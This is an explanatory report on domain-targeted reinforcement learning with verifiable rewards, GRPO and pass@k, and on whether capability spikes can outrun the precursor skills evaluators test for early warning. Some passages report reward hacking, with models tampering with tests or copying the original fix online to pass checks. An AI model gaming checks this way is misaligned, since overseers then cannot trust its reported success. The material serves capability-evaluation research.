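# Domain-targeted reinforcement learning and out-of-order capability spikes in AI models

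## What this training is, and what would count as an out-of-order spike

Domain-targeted reinforcement learning trains AI models by rewarding them for succeeding at tasks from one field, such as mathematics, programming or computer security. Since late 2024, it has helped raise some abilities far ahead of others. A capability spike is a jump in one field that puts a model's ability there well ahead of its other abilities or of the earlier trend. The spike is out of order if it takes the model past a hard and possibly dangerous level of skill while the easier skills that evaluators watch for warning have barely changed. Capability spikes are easy to find, but out-of-order spikes are much harder to establish because doing so takes several measurements of the same models at the same dates.

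### How the training works

Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces the base model. Pretraining takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and receives a reward for the desirable ones. Somebody has to judge the quality of a polite letter, but a machine can often check a sum or a computer program. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) relies on such automatic checks.

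In this kind of training, a model might be asked to fix a small program whose calendar function gives the wrong answer for 29 February. The model reads and edits the code, and one complete attempt is called a rollout. A test that the original program fails then scores the attempt 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. The model makes several attempts at each task; *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 16 for each question. If three of the 16 pass, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its internal parts act on one another, to make the choices in those three attempts slightly more likely and the choices in the other 13 slightly less likely. The process repeats over many thousands of tasks.

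The test in this example is the verifier. In mathematics, the verifier may be a known answer or a proof checker. The RL environment consists of the verifier and the files and tools the model may use. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI in January 2026, describe environments that imitate whole products, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program in which the model must build a table of revenue by region. Training is targeted when developers choose the tasks to raise ability in one domain. Any improvement in a domain that the training did not include is transfer.

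The verifier in such a scheme checks only the result. Guo and colleagues rewarded correct final answers and a set format, but put no constraint on the reasoning that led to the answers. A model in the calendar task therefore gets credit for reading error messages well only when this helps it pass.

The method also needs some attempts to succeed and others to fail. If all 16 have the same result, the algorithm has no basis for favoring some over others. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks at which the model already succeeds 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. Researchers write the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds as pass@k. With three passes in 16, the calendar task has a pass@1 of about 19%, and a pass@16 of about 96% if the attempts are independent. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue,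 Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses pass@k with a large k to gauge what a model can solve at all, since a single attempt mostly reflects how reliably it does so.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) briefly described the method as large-scale reinforcement learning on that chain of reasoning, and reported that performance kept improving with more of this training. Barber and Denain trace the present wave of reinforcement learning to o1, which they say OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers. The gains over OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o were large but uneven. On a single attempt at the AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, o1 raised the score from 9.3% to 74.4%. On one set of graduate-level science questions,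 scores rose from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics but only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology. Human raters preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o by a wide margin for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but did not prefer it for some ordinary language tasks.

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on open post-training methods, though researchers had already used the method for mathematics alone. *DeepSeek-R1*, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025, made the method widely available with a full account of the model's training stages. In its most informative experiment, DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, without any worked examples in between. Guo and colleagues report in the later journal version that R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions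 and 16 attempts per question. They also report that it remained limited at writing and open-ended questions, which they attribute to the narrow focus of its training.

According to the same paper, DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the checks took too long to run, and its final model, R1, improved little in that area over the company's previous model. Which skills improved sharply therefore depended partly on how quickly the model's work could be checked. Developers have since extended the method to many kinds of office and agent work, from expense reports to customer databases.

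### Precursor skills as early warnings

Evaluators test models for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. They set a threshold, the level of ability in a domain at which they judge that the risk changes. The threshold may be a score on a set of tasks or a time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes to do it, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%.

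Testing only for a dangerous ability gives little warning of it, because a model that scores zero may be several generations or a single training run away from success. Evaluators therefore also test precursor skills, which are easier or component skills that they presume a model needs before it can do the harder task. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, borrowed the idea from the event trees that engineers draw for nuclear accidents. They define a precursor strictly, as a "but for" skill without which the harder action is impossible. In their example, a thief who wants to empty a vault must be able to pick locks, which takes a steady hand and knowledge of mechanisms, and before any of that must be able to see or feel the vault. AI companies had already drawn up looser lists for their safety frameworks. Anthropic's precursors to autonomous operation, for instance,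 included navigating computer systems, accumulating resources and exploiting software flaws. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes that standards bodies agree on common lists of precursors to serve as early red lines.

All this assumes that easier or component skills appear before dangerous ones, and early enough for somebody to notice. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) criticize this assumption in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. In their view, it requires that precursor skills exist, that evaluators can measure them, and that the gap in difficulty between a precursor and the dangerous capability is wide enough that a model won't cross it between one round of tests and the next. They think developers have not justified any of these conditions.

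There is some evidence for the assumption, though it comes from pretraining. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, built simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or putting a word in capitals, and chained them into composites, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They followed these tasks through the pretraining of open models with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. In 54 of the 76 cases they counted, the composite skill appeared no earlier than its components. In 19 it appeared before one component, and in three before both. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, found that in three open model families, the ability to continue a repeated sequence formed after an internal mechanism it depends on, which tracks the previous word or word-piece.

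Components usually come first when a model learns from broad text, with exceptions in more than a quarter of Liu and colleagues' cases. The tasks were small, and so were most of the models. Broad text also gives a model practice at the components whether or not anyone intends it, while RLVR rewards success at whatever tasks a developer has picked. The finding therefore makes the assumption only a reasonable starting point for RLVR.

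### Three claims that people run together

People often describe AI progress as "spiky" or "jagged". Jaggedness means that a model's skills are uneven compared with those of humans, and people use the word to make at least three claims.

Nobody disputes that models are better in some domains than in others, as o1's scores in physics and biology show. This is compatible with the assumption that, within a domain, models learn to solve easy problems before hard ones. A model's physics can improve in that order while its biology stays the same, and an evaluator who tests the right domain will still get a warning.

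A stronger claim is that a model does hard tasks in a domain while failing easier ones in the same domain. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (2024) scored how consistently models that solve a harder problem also solve an easier one. GPT-4, the best model at the time, scored 92.2%, and its failures included being distracted by irrelevant details and misreading the question. Some of these look like lapses in a skill the model has. Other gaps are wider. In Guo and colleagues' figures, R1-Zero reached the 80th percentile on Codeforces, a programming contest site, but scored only 12% on Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing existing code.

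Editing existing code is probably easier than winning coding contests for many working programmers, but the order of difficulty may be different for a model. Still, *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found that human difficulty ratings could be decoded from a model's internal activity, and that this signal grew stronger during reinforcement learning. If a model does learn a harder task before an easier one, failure on the easy tests no longer shows that the hard task is out of reach.

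For early warning, the most important claim is that a model passes a threshold before the component skills have improved. This is an out-of-order spike. Barnett and Thiergart describe it as a case with no warning period, and suggest that a common cause could lift the precursor and the dangerous ability together, which would also break the assumption that the precursor improves first. Scores from a single day cannot establish an out-of-order spike, because a model that fails some easy tasks today may have improved a great deal at them last year, before it could do the hard one.

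Under Pistillo and Stix's strict definition, a precursor skill is indispensable, so no model can succeed without it and an out-of-order spike is impossible by definition. An apparent spike would mean that the supposed precursor was dispensable, that the model already had as much of it as the task required, or that the test failed to detect it. The definition of a precursor skill should therefore include the word "presumed".

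### An invented example

Suppose a developer tests Model A in March and its successor, Model B, in September. The target task is to break into a simulated company network, and the threshold is 50%. The evaluators presume this takes three precursor skills, one after another. Scores on unrelated subjects rise by a point or two. The last two columns give two possible results for Model B.

| Task | Model A | Model B, ordinary spike | Model B, out-of-order spike |
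|---|---|---|---|
| Target: break into the network | 2% | 56% | 56% |
| Precursor: find a flaw in a program | 35% | 85% | 37% |
| Precursor: write code that exploits a known flaw | 22% | 80% | 24% |
| Precursor: get from one machine to the next | 30% | 82% | 29% |

In the ordinary spike, the target score rises sharply, but the precursor scores explain the rise. If the three steps succeed independently, the chance of completing all of them is the product of the three precursor scores, which is 2% for Model A and 56% for Model B. An intermediate version probably had a score of about 55% on each precursor. It would have scored only 17% on the target, and testing it would have warned evaluators in time. Without a test between March and September, the warning would have come too late, even though the skills arrived in the expected order.

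In the out-of-order spike, the same product is about 3%, but the measured figure is 56%. Either Model B is not getting in by the presumed route, or one of the measurements is wrong.

If the developer publishes only the target score for Model B, both columns fit. Telling them apart requires precursor tests on Model B itself, using the same version on the same date as the target test. Scores from March, or from a sister model with different post-training, are not enough. The tests must also use the same tools and number of attempts. Barnett and Thiergart cite a case in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws under one test procedure, and 71% on the first attempt after other researchers built better supporting software around it. Testing the target carefully but the precursors carelessly would make an out-of-order spike appear in the results even if the model had none.

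The precursor tests also need enough tasks. With 50 tasks per skill and scores near 35%, the standard error on the difference between two models is almost 10 percentage points, so a real rise of 10 points could be mistaken for no change. With 400 tasks, the standard error is a little over 3 points. Evaluators should decide beforehand what counts as a change in absolute scores, because Liu and colleagues found a stable order of skills across models only when they used fixed accuracy levels. The order was much less stable when they measured each model against its own best score. Precursor scores also need room to rise. If Model A had already scored 95% on every precursor, a later jump in the target would show only that something else had been missing.

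Last, somebody has to read the transcripts of the successful attempts. Model B may have found a default password that the simulation's designers left in place, in which case the target was easier than it looked. It may have satisfied the verifier without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Or it may have found flaws and written exploits with ease, in which case the precursor tests need fixing.

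## Why a reward in one domain can lift one skill alone

Because the training algorithm compares a model's attempts with each other, reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally. Easier skills and component skills therefore usually improve first, which makes out-of-order spikes like that of the invented Model B less likely. Improvement also concentrates in fields where somebody has built tasks and checks, which makes ordinary capability spikes likely.

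### How GRPO compares attempts

Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, or a variant of it. Earlier methods trained a second model to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO saves that expense by comparing each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same task. It works as follows:

1. The model makes G attempts at one task, where G is the group size.
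2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward R, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, μ, from each reward.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, σ. This gives the attempt's advantage, (R − μ)/σ.
5. It adjusts the model's weights to make every word-piece in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A cap limits how far one update can push the probabilities.

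In the calendar task, three of 16 attempts passed. The mean reward is 0.19 and the standard deviation is 0.39, so each pass has an advantage of about +2.1 and each failure about −0.5. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been +3.9, because a success gets more weight when it is rarer.

Every part of an attempt gets the same advantage. If the model misreads an error message but happens to find the right fix, the update reinforces the misreading too. But over many attempts, correct readings accompany success more often than misreadings do, which is how a component skill improves without a reward of its own.

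If all 16 attempts have the same result, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved a more general result for pass-or-fail rewards in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. The average difference between the passing and failing attempts gives the direction of the update, and the algorithm multiplies this difference by the standard deviation of the rewards. With k passes in G attempts, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. For 16 attempts, it is 0.5 with eight passes, 0.24 with one, and zero with none or 16.

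Groups with no signal are common. If the model's success rate on a task is p, the chance that a group of G attempts gives no signal is p^G + (1 − p)^G. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to about 216,000 mathematics problems, using the success rates of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, over 64 attempts at each. On average, 44% of the problems would give no signal with groups of eight, and 17% would give none with groups of 64. The model never solved 4% of the problems. It may still be able to solve some of those, since a model with a true success rate of 1% has about a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row.

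The training method in *DAPO* (2025) discards these groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. This avoids empty updates, but *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that it mostly throws out the hardest and easiest problems, which biases training toward problems of medium difficulty. The alternative is to make more attempts at the hard problems, but the number needed rises quickly as the success rate p falls. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the average number of attempts needed to get both a success and a failure as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1. That is about 10 attempts at a success rate of 10%, 50 at 2%, and 10,000 at 0.01%.

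### Why component skills usually come first

If a model succeeds on 2% of its attempts at a task, a group of 64 attempts has about a 73% chance of containing at least one success. For a task with a 0.01% success rate, that chance is about 0.6%. The model could do both tasks in principle, but only the first is practical to train on directly.

Tasks with several steps easily fall into the second category, because the chances of success at each step are multiplied together. The table shows a task whose five steps must all succeed, assuming that the steps are independent.

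| Success rate of each step | Success rate of the whole task | Groups of 64 with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 0.06% |
| 30% | 0.24% | 14% |
| 50% | 3% | 87% |
| 70% | 17% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 59% | over 99.9% |

If a model completes each step of a five-step task one time in ten, it completes the whole task once in 100,000 attempts, and a developer would run about 1,560 groups for each success. A task that needs only one of the steps would give a useful signal in almost every group. A model that trains on both kinds of task therefore learns the single steps first, and can learn the five-step task once the steps are reliable enough. Precursor tests depend on this kind of lead, in which evaluators would see scores on the steps rise from 10% to about 50% while the score on the whole task was still at or below 3%.

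The lead is shorter if pretraining has already brought each step to 50%. Reinforcement learning can then train on the whole task from the start, and the steps and the whole task improve together. When each step rises from 50% to 90%, the whole task rises from 3% to 59%, much like the ordinary spike in the invented example.

The assumption of independence ignores the fact that a model that notices a failed step can often try again. If it gets ten tries at each step, and each try works one time in ten, it completes a step 65% of the time and the whole task about 12% of the time. A general habit of checking and retrying, perhaps learned in another field, could therefore raise the score on the whole task from almost zero while the score for a single try at each step stayed at 10%. This would look like an out-of-order spike, but the spike would disappear if the component tests also allowed ten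 tries. Retrying only helps if the model can recognize failure and if failing does no lasting damage. Programming errors often meet these conditions, but an intrusion that sets off an alarm meets them less often.

A shortcut that skips some of the steps has a similar effect, because the verifier checks only the result.

### Getting past near-zero success

Developers have three main ways to train on tasks that a model almost never completes: example solutions, partial rewards and graded difficulty.

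Fine-tuning on example solutions before reinforcement learning gives the model feedback on each step instead of one verdict at the end. Barber and Denain point out that it is also practical where successes are rare, since one good solution is enough to train on. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried this with only 20 mathematics problems in each of three rounds, ten that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it failed to solve in 256. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions and then ran GRPO on a wider set of problems suited to its current level. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, pass@256 ended an average of 9.8 percentage points above the starting models, while ordinary RLVR left it 0.5 points below. The comparison does not separate the effect of the examples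 from that of the choice of problems. Whether reinforcement learning alone can start from zero success is disputed.

Partial rewards give credit for part of a task. Suppose the five-step task gives a fifth of the reward for each step completed in order. Even if each step succeeds only one time in ten, about 10% of attempts then receive some reward, and nearly every group of 64 attempts contains differences in reward that the model can learn from. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 technical report on the company's first in-house reasoning model, describes a version of this for simulated business software, where the developers had a language model split tasks into sub-tasks and grade each one separately. This rewards component skills directly, so improvement should show up early in tests of those skills. The drawback is that each part needs a reliable check.

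Graded difficulty means training on a range of tasks, so that progress on easier ones makes harder ones learnable. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analyzed this mathematically in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* for a small model that must apply a series of operations in the right order. The model can perform each operation from the start but gets a reward only if the final result is right. Reinforcement learning works for short series, but beyond a critical length, the initial training signal shrinks exponentially as the series gets longer.

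When a model trains on tasks of mixed lengths, its progress depends on the gaps between those lengths. If each length is, say, twice the previous one, the model starts to improve at the next length before it has mastered the last, and progress is steady. If the gaps are very large, the model masters one length, then scores almost nothing on the next for a long time before its score rises quickly to near-perfect. During the plateau, practice on the shorter tasks keeps improving the model's internal workings, although its score on those tasks can hardly rise any further. Huang and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths. With large gaps, scores on some of the longer problems rose late and suddenly, while scores on others stayed low.

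This makes early warning difficult, even though the model learns the easier tasks first. An evaluator who tested only single operations would have seen near-perfect scores throughout. One who tested short series would have seen scores rise to nearly 100% and stay there, with no sign of when the jump to longer series would come. Tests at intermediate lengths would probably have shown the jump coming. However, the analysis starts with a model that already has the component skills, so it cannot show whether a model could pass a threshold while still lacking them.

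### The pass rates that developers aim for

Barber and Denain's 18 interviewees, who build and use RL environments, described much the same practice. Several wanted a minimum pass rate of 2 or 3%, and one suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. The tasks at 0% become learnable after some training on the others. Once the model passes a task about 70% of the time, the developer might replace that task with a harder one. Another interviewee warned that a task at 0% may be impossible, unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer. A researcher also wanted tasks to draw on common skills, because this allows progress on one task to help with the next.

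The lower limit is consistent with a group size of 64. The upper limit must have another reason, because the standard deviation at a 70% pass rate is 0.46, close to its maximum of 0.5. Presumably the model has less to gain from a task it already passes that often, and the computing time is better spent on other tasks.

Microsoft AI used a stricter lower limit. The model first made 16 attempts at each problem, and the developers kept the problem only if between one and 12 succeeded. The model then completed a group of 128 attempts, and the developers kept the problem only if the pass rate was between 10% and 80%. A problem with a 2% success rate would produce two or three passes in 128 and would almost certainly be dropped. Under this rule, the model can't train on a hard problem until practice on other problems has raised its success rate, so it trains on easier problems first.

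### Why some fields get the rewards

The same reasoning applies to every field. Which fields a model improves in depends on where developers can easily check its work and where they choose to train it.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it works takes years. Preparation can make checking easier. Once somebody has written an answer key or thorough tests, a machine can score any number of attempts.

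Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The tasks best suited to training have answers that everyone agrees on, and checks that take seconds, run in parallel and closely track the quality of the work. It also helps if the score can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. He therefore expects a "jagged edge" of intelligence, with AI much stronger at verifiable tasks.

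Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar argument in *Verifiability* in November 2025. He describes verifiability as the extent to which an AI can practice something. The model must be able to start afresh, make many attempts and get an automatic reward. Skills that can't be practiced this way have to improve through generalization or weaker methods such as imitation.

In a talk in April 2026, Karpathy added that developers' priorities also matter. *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, jc-aiwiki's notes on the talk, gives chess as an example. GPT-4 reportedly played better than GPT-3.5 because OpenAI chose to add chess data to pretraining. Developers make a similar choice in reinforcement learning when they decide which environments to build, so models can lag in a field where answers are easy to check because nobody has trained them for it.

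The "law" is a conjecture, and Wei's main evidence for it is weak. He notes that most proposed benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. He also notes that benchmarks that are hard to check tend not to become popular, so the well-known ones are a skewed sample. R1's small gains in software engineering, where DeepSeek's checks were slow, are better evidence.

Even if the conjecture is right, it mainly concerns differences between fields and gives no reason to expect a model to learn a field's hard tasks before its easy ones. The order of learning could change if a whole task is easier to check than its parts. For example, a test can show in seconds that a repaired program works, but it takes an expert to judge whether the model understood the fault. Developers will then reward the repair and leave understanding to improve as a by-product. If understanding improves only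 in the form the repair requires, a separate quiz about faults might not detect the improvement.

### Microsoft AI's three climbs

Microsoft AI's report describes in unusual detail how a developer raises ability in a chosen field. The team started from a base model whose training data contained no written-out reasoning by other models, and trained three specialists from it. They trained one on mathematics, science and competitive programming, another on software engineering and tool use, and a third on helpfulness and safety. The three "climbs", as the team calls them, used the same basic method with different tasks and rewards.

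Most of the work went into making tasks that a machine could check. For software engineering, the team began with 102 million proposed code changes from GitHub. About 4.9 million met its conditions, such as a link to a reported problem. An AI agent then tried to turn each one into a working environment, with tests that failed before the original programmer's fix and passed after it. Only 265,617 candidates, or 5.5%, passed all the checks. Even in software, which is among the easiest fields to verify, it took a lot of work to build checks that are easy to run.

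Some attempts also passed the checks because the model found the original fix on the internet or in the project's stored history, or tampered with the tests. The team cut off or restricted internet access, deleted the later history and restored the test files before grading. Otherwise GRPO would have reinforced these tricks just like genuine repairs.

The team reports that scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training, over thousands of steps. Huang and colleagues' theory predicts steady progress for well-graded tasks. But an average over many problems can rise smoothly even if the model masters each one suddenly, so these curves are weak evidence about jumps in individual skills.

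When the team added mathematics and science tasks to the software training, performance on software engineering and tool use improved. The software and tool tasks did not affect performance in mathematics and science. A reward in one domain can therefore lift one skill alone, but whether it does depends on the domain.

The team then fine-tuned a single model on successful attempts by the three specialists and finished with a short round of reinforcement learning, mostly on safety and style. It kept some science and programming tasks in this round because, without them, reasoning on complex tasks slowly got worse. The final model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering.

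The team used the same kind of fine-tuning to transfer progress to newer base models, and found that about a million worked attempts were enough to match the model that produced them. A skill that took thousands of training steps to build can therefore appear in a new model after one stage of fine-tuning. Evaluators who see only the finished models would see a sudden jump in a skill that the developer saw improve gradually.

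### What the theory predicts

The theory makes several predictions that experiments and measurements of released models can test.

- If a model never completes a task in many thousands of attempts, reinforcement learning on that task alone should leave it there. Example solutions, partial rewards or easier versions should make it trainable. Steady improvement from zero without any of these would count against the theory.
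- Improvement should concentrate in fields where checking is cheap and developers have built tasks. The tasks have to exist before the training, so spending on a field should precede a spike in it. Equally large gains in fields without such tasks would mean that transfer matters more than the choice of training tasks.
- Within a field, component skills should improve before the target or together with it, and the target should rise more steeply when it requires many steps.
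- Training tasks with large gaps in difficulty should produce long plateaus and sudden jumps. Well-graded tasks should produce steadier progress.
- An out-of-order spike should have a cause that evaluators can find, such as a shortcut, a new habit of retrying, or a new ability to combine components that were already good enough. If evaluators with sound component tests ruled all of these out, the assumption that components come first would be in serious trouble.

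## Whether the training adds abilities or sharpens old ones

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR lets a model solve problems that its base model could not (expansion) or only makes it more reliable at problems that the base model already solved occasionally (sharpening). If training only sharpens, evaluators could predict a spike by giving the base model enough attempts. The hypothetical Model A broke into the network in 2% of attempts, so evaluators who ran 256 attempts would have had a 99% chance of seeing at least one success, long before Model B succeeded routinely.

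In controlled experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mostly sharpens abilities the model already has. But training with partial credit or a few worked solutions has taken small models from no success in 128 or 256 attempts to frequent success. Sampling many attempts before training can therefore reveal some spikes in advance, but a spike is still possible even if every attempt fails. Several of the experiments started with a model that had already had some post-training, and they measured changes relative to that model.

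### Estimating pass@k

The simplest way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts at a problem and see whether any succeeds, but the result depends heavily on luck. Researchers usually make a larger number of attempts, n, and count the successes, c. They then calculate how many of the possible selections of k attempts would contain at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the share of selections that contain only failures. In the calendar task, three of 16 attempts passed. There are 1,820 possible selections of four attempts from the 16, and 715 of them contain only failures. The estimate of pass@4 is therefore 1 − 715/1,820, or about 61%. A benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over its problems.

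If k equals n, the estimate is 100% for any problem with at least one success and 0% for the rest. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k on each curve, so the last point on each curve is the share of problems that the model solved at least once.

A model that scores zero on a problem may still be able to solve it. Cai and colleagues calculate that 256 failures in a row put a 95% upper limit of about 1.2% on the true success rate. By the same formula, the limit is 4.6% after 64 failures and 0.07% after 4,096. Unless the sampling procedure cuts off unlikely words, a language model in principle gives every possible text some tiny probability and would eventually solve every problem with unlimited attempts. Saying that a model "cannot" solve a problem therefore always means that it did not solve it in the number of attempts made.

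### The evidence for sharpening

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on six mathematics benchmarks, using Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They also made smaller comparisons on programming and on mathematics problems with images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem. On Minerva, one of the six benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts per problem.

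The gap grew during training. In one run, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the starting model missed.

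A model can guess the answer to a mathematics problem, and more attempts give it more chances to guess correctly. The team therefore read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest school word problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. The results for programming followed the same pattern, even though programs are very hard to guess.

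Yue and colleagues went further and concluded that all the trained model's reasoning already existed in the base model. The evidence for this is weaker. They measured the base model's perplexity, which reflects how unlikely it was to produce each token on average, on 16 of the trained model's answers to each of two problems. Perplexity was low, but an average can hide a single unlikely step. If one decisive token in a 1,000-token answer has a one-in-10,000 chance, it raises perplexity by less than 1%, yet the base model would almost never produce it.

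By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) also found that current RLVR mostly preserves the range of problems the base model can solve.

### Checking the crossings

Some researchers doubt that the base model overtakes the trained one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that pass@k gives too much credit for right answers reached through bad reasoning. It found benefits from RLVR at every k when the reasoning also had to be correct. Yue and colleagues found that most of the base model's rare successes were sound, but they checked only a few dozen problems.

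In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) tested the crossings statistically. All the points on a pass@k curve come from the same attempts, so separate error bars at each k can't establish that two curves cross. Yang instead used a single test of the whole curve, which required the trained model to be clearly ahead at one k and clearly behind at a larger one. Of nine public RLVR models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. None did after a correction for testing nine models. Such a test can miss a small crossing, so the result mainly shows that the published curves were weaker evidence than they looked.

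The limit on answer length also affects whether the curves cross. Answers cut off by the limit count as failures, and this happens more often to base models. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one 1.5-billion-parameter starting model reached the limit in 30.6% of attempts, compared with 12.2% for DeepScaleR, which developers had trained from it with RLVR. The curves did not cross at that limit. They appeared to cross at 16,000 tokens, and at 32,000 the crossing was statistically supported.

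Yang then used the longest limit on 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training set. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their starting model somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. For two models with 7 billion parameters, the results did not establish a loss within 128 attempts. Yang also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with four versions of GRPO and tested the results with up to 4,096 attempts at each of 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and stayed behind, while a version that learned from example solutions stayed ahead throughout.

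The crossing is therefore real for some small models, even though hard problems became easier on average. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After RLVR, one of the small models solved the first 105 times and the second not at all. The loss at large k came from 2 to 3% of the problems that the starting model had solved, on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. Even when Yang gave it as many as 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to start from, it still failed on most of these problems.

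*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly concluded, from experiments on one model family, that RLVR helps when a model's most common answer is right and does harm when the model gives the right answer only rarely.

### Gains behind a falling average

For early warning, the problems a model starts solving matter more than those it stops solving. A falling pass@256 shows only that losses outnumber gains. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined the two separately by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard set of mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but a larger number of others stopped being solvable.

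They attribute the losses to how training effort is divided among problems. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the success rate is probably around 12.5%, and a model with that rate is practically certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't improve the model's pass@256, but it makes the model's answers less varied. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training set, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

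The team then trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO would get no signal from eight failures, but here each failure scored −1, so presumably the model was still pushed away from what it had tried. Many of these problems may have had a success rate of a few percent, since eight attempts are too few to distinguish a low rate from zero. Still, the result shows that the choice of problems can determine whether pass@256 rises or falls.

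### Training for longer

In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues responded to the sharpening argument by arguing that earlier experiments had stopped after only a few hundred steps, before new abilities had time to develop. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, periodically resetting the optimizer, which carries information from one update to the next, and the reference model, an earlier version that the trained model should not stray too far from. Sun, Cao and colleagues summarize the result in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) as an expansion of the model's abilities on tasks where the starting model did poorly, particularly two-dimensional puzzles made of letters.

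The ProRL model was one of the two small models that fell behind in Yang's test on new mathematics problems, somewhere between 12 and 63 attempts. It also solved one AIME problem 105 times and the other not at all. Both results can be right. The starting model had already learned mathematics from DeepSeek-R1's solutions but probably had much less practice with letter puzzles, so it had more left to learn about them.

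Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, proposed in October 2025 that sharpening and expansion are two stages of the same process. Their argument starts from the expected change in z, the score that determines how likely the model is to make a particular choice v:

Δz(v) = η π(v) [(1 − π(v)) A(v) − Σ π(u) A(u)]

Here π is the current probability of a choice, A is its advantage, η sets the size of the update, and the sum runs over all the other choices u. Because π(v) multiplies everything else, the probability of a very rare choice hardly changes at first, however good the choice is. Good choices that the model already makes often become more likely. Once their probabilities are close to 1, they can't rise much further, and the probability of a better choice that turns up occasionally can begin to catch up.

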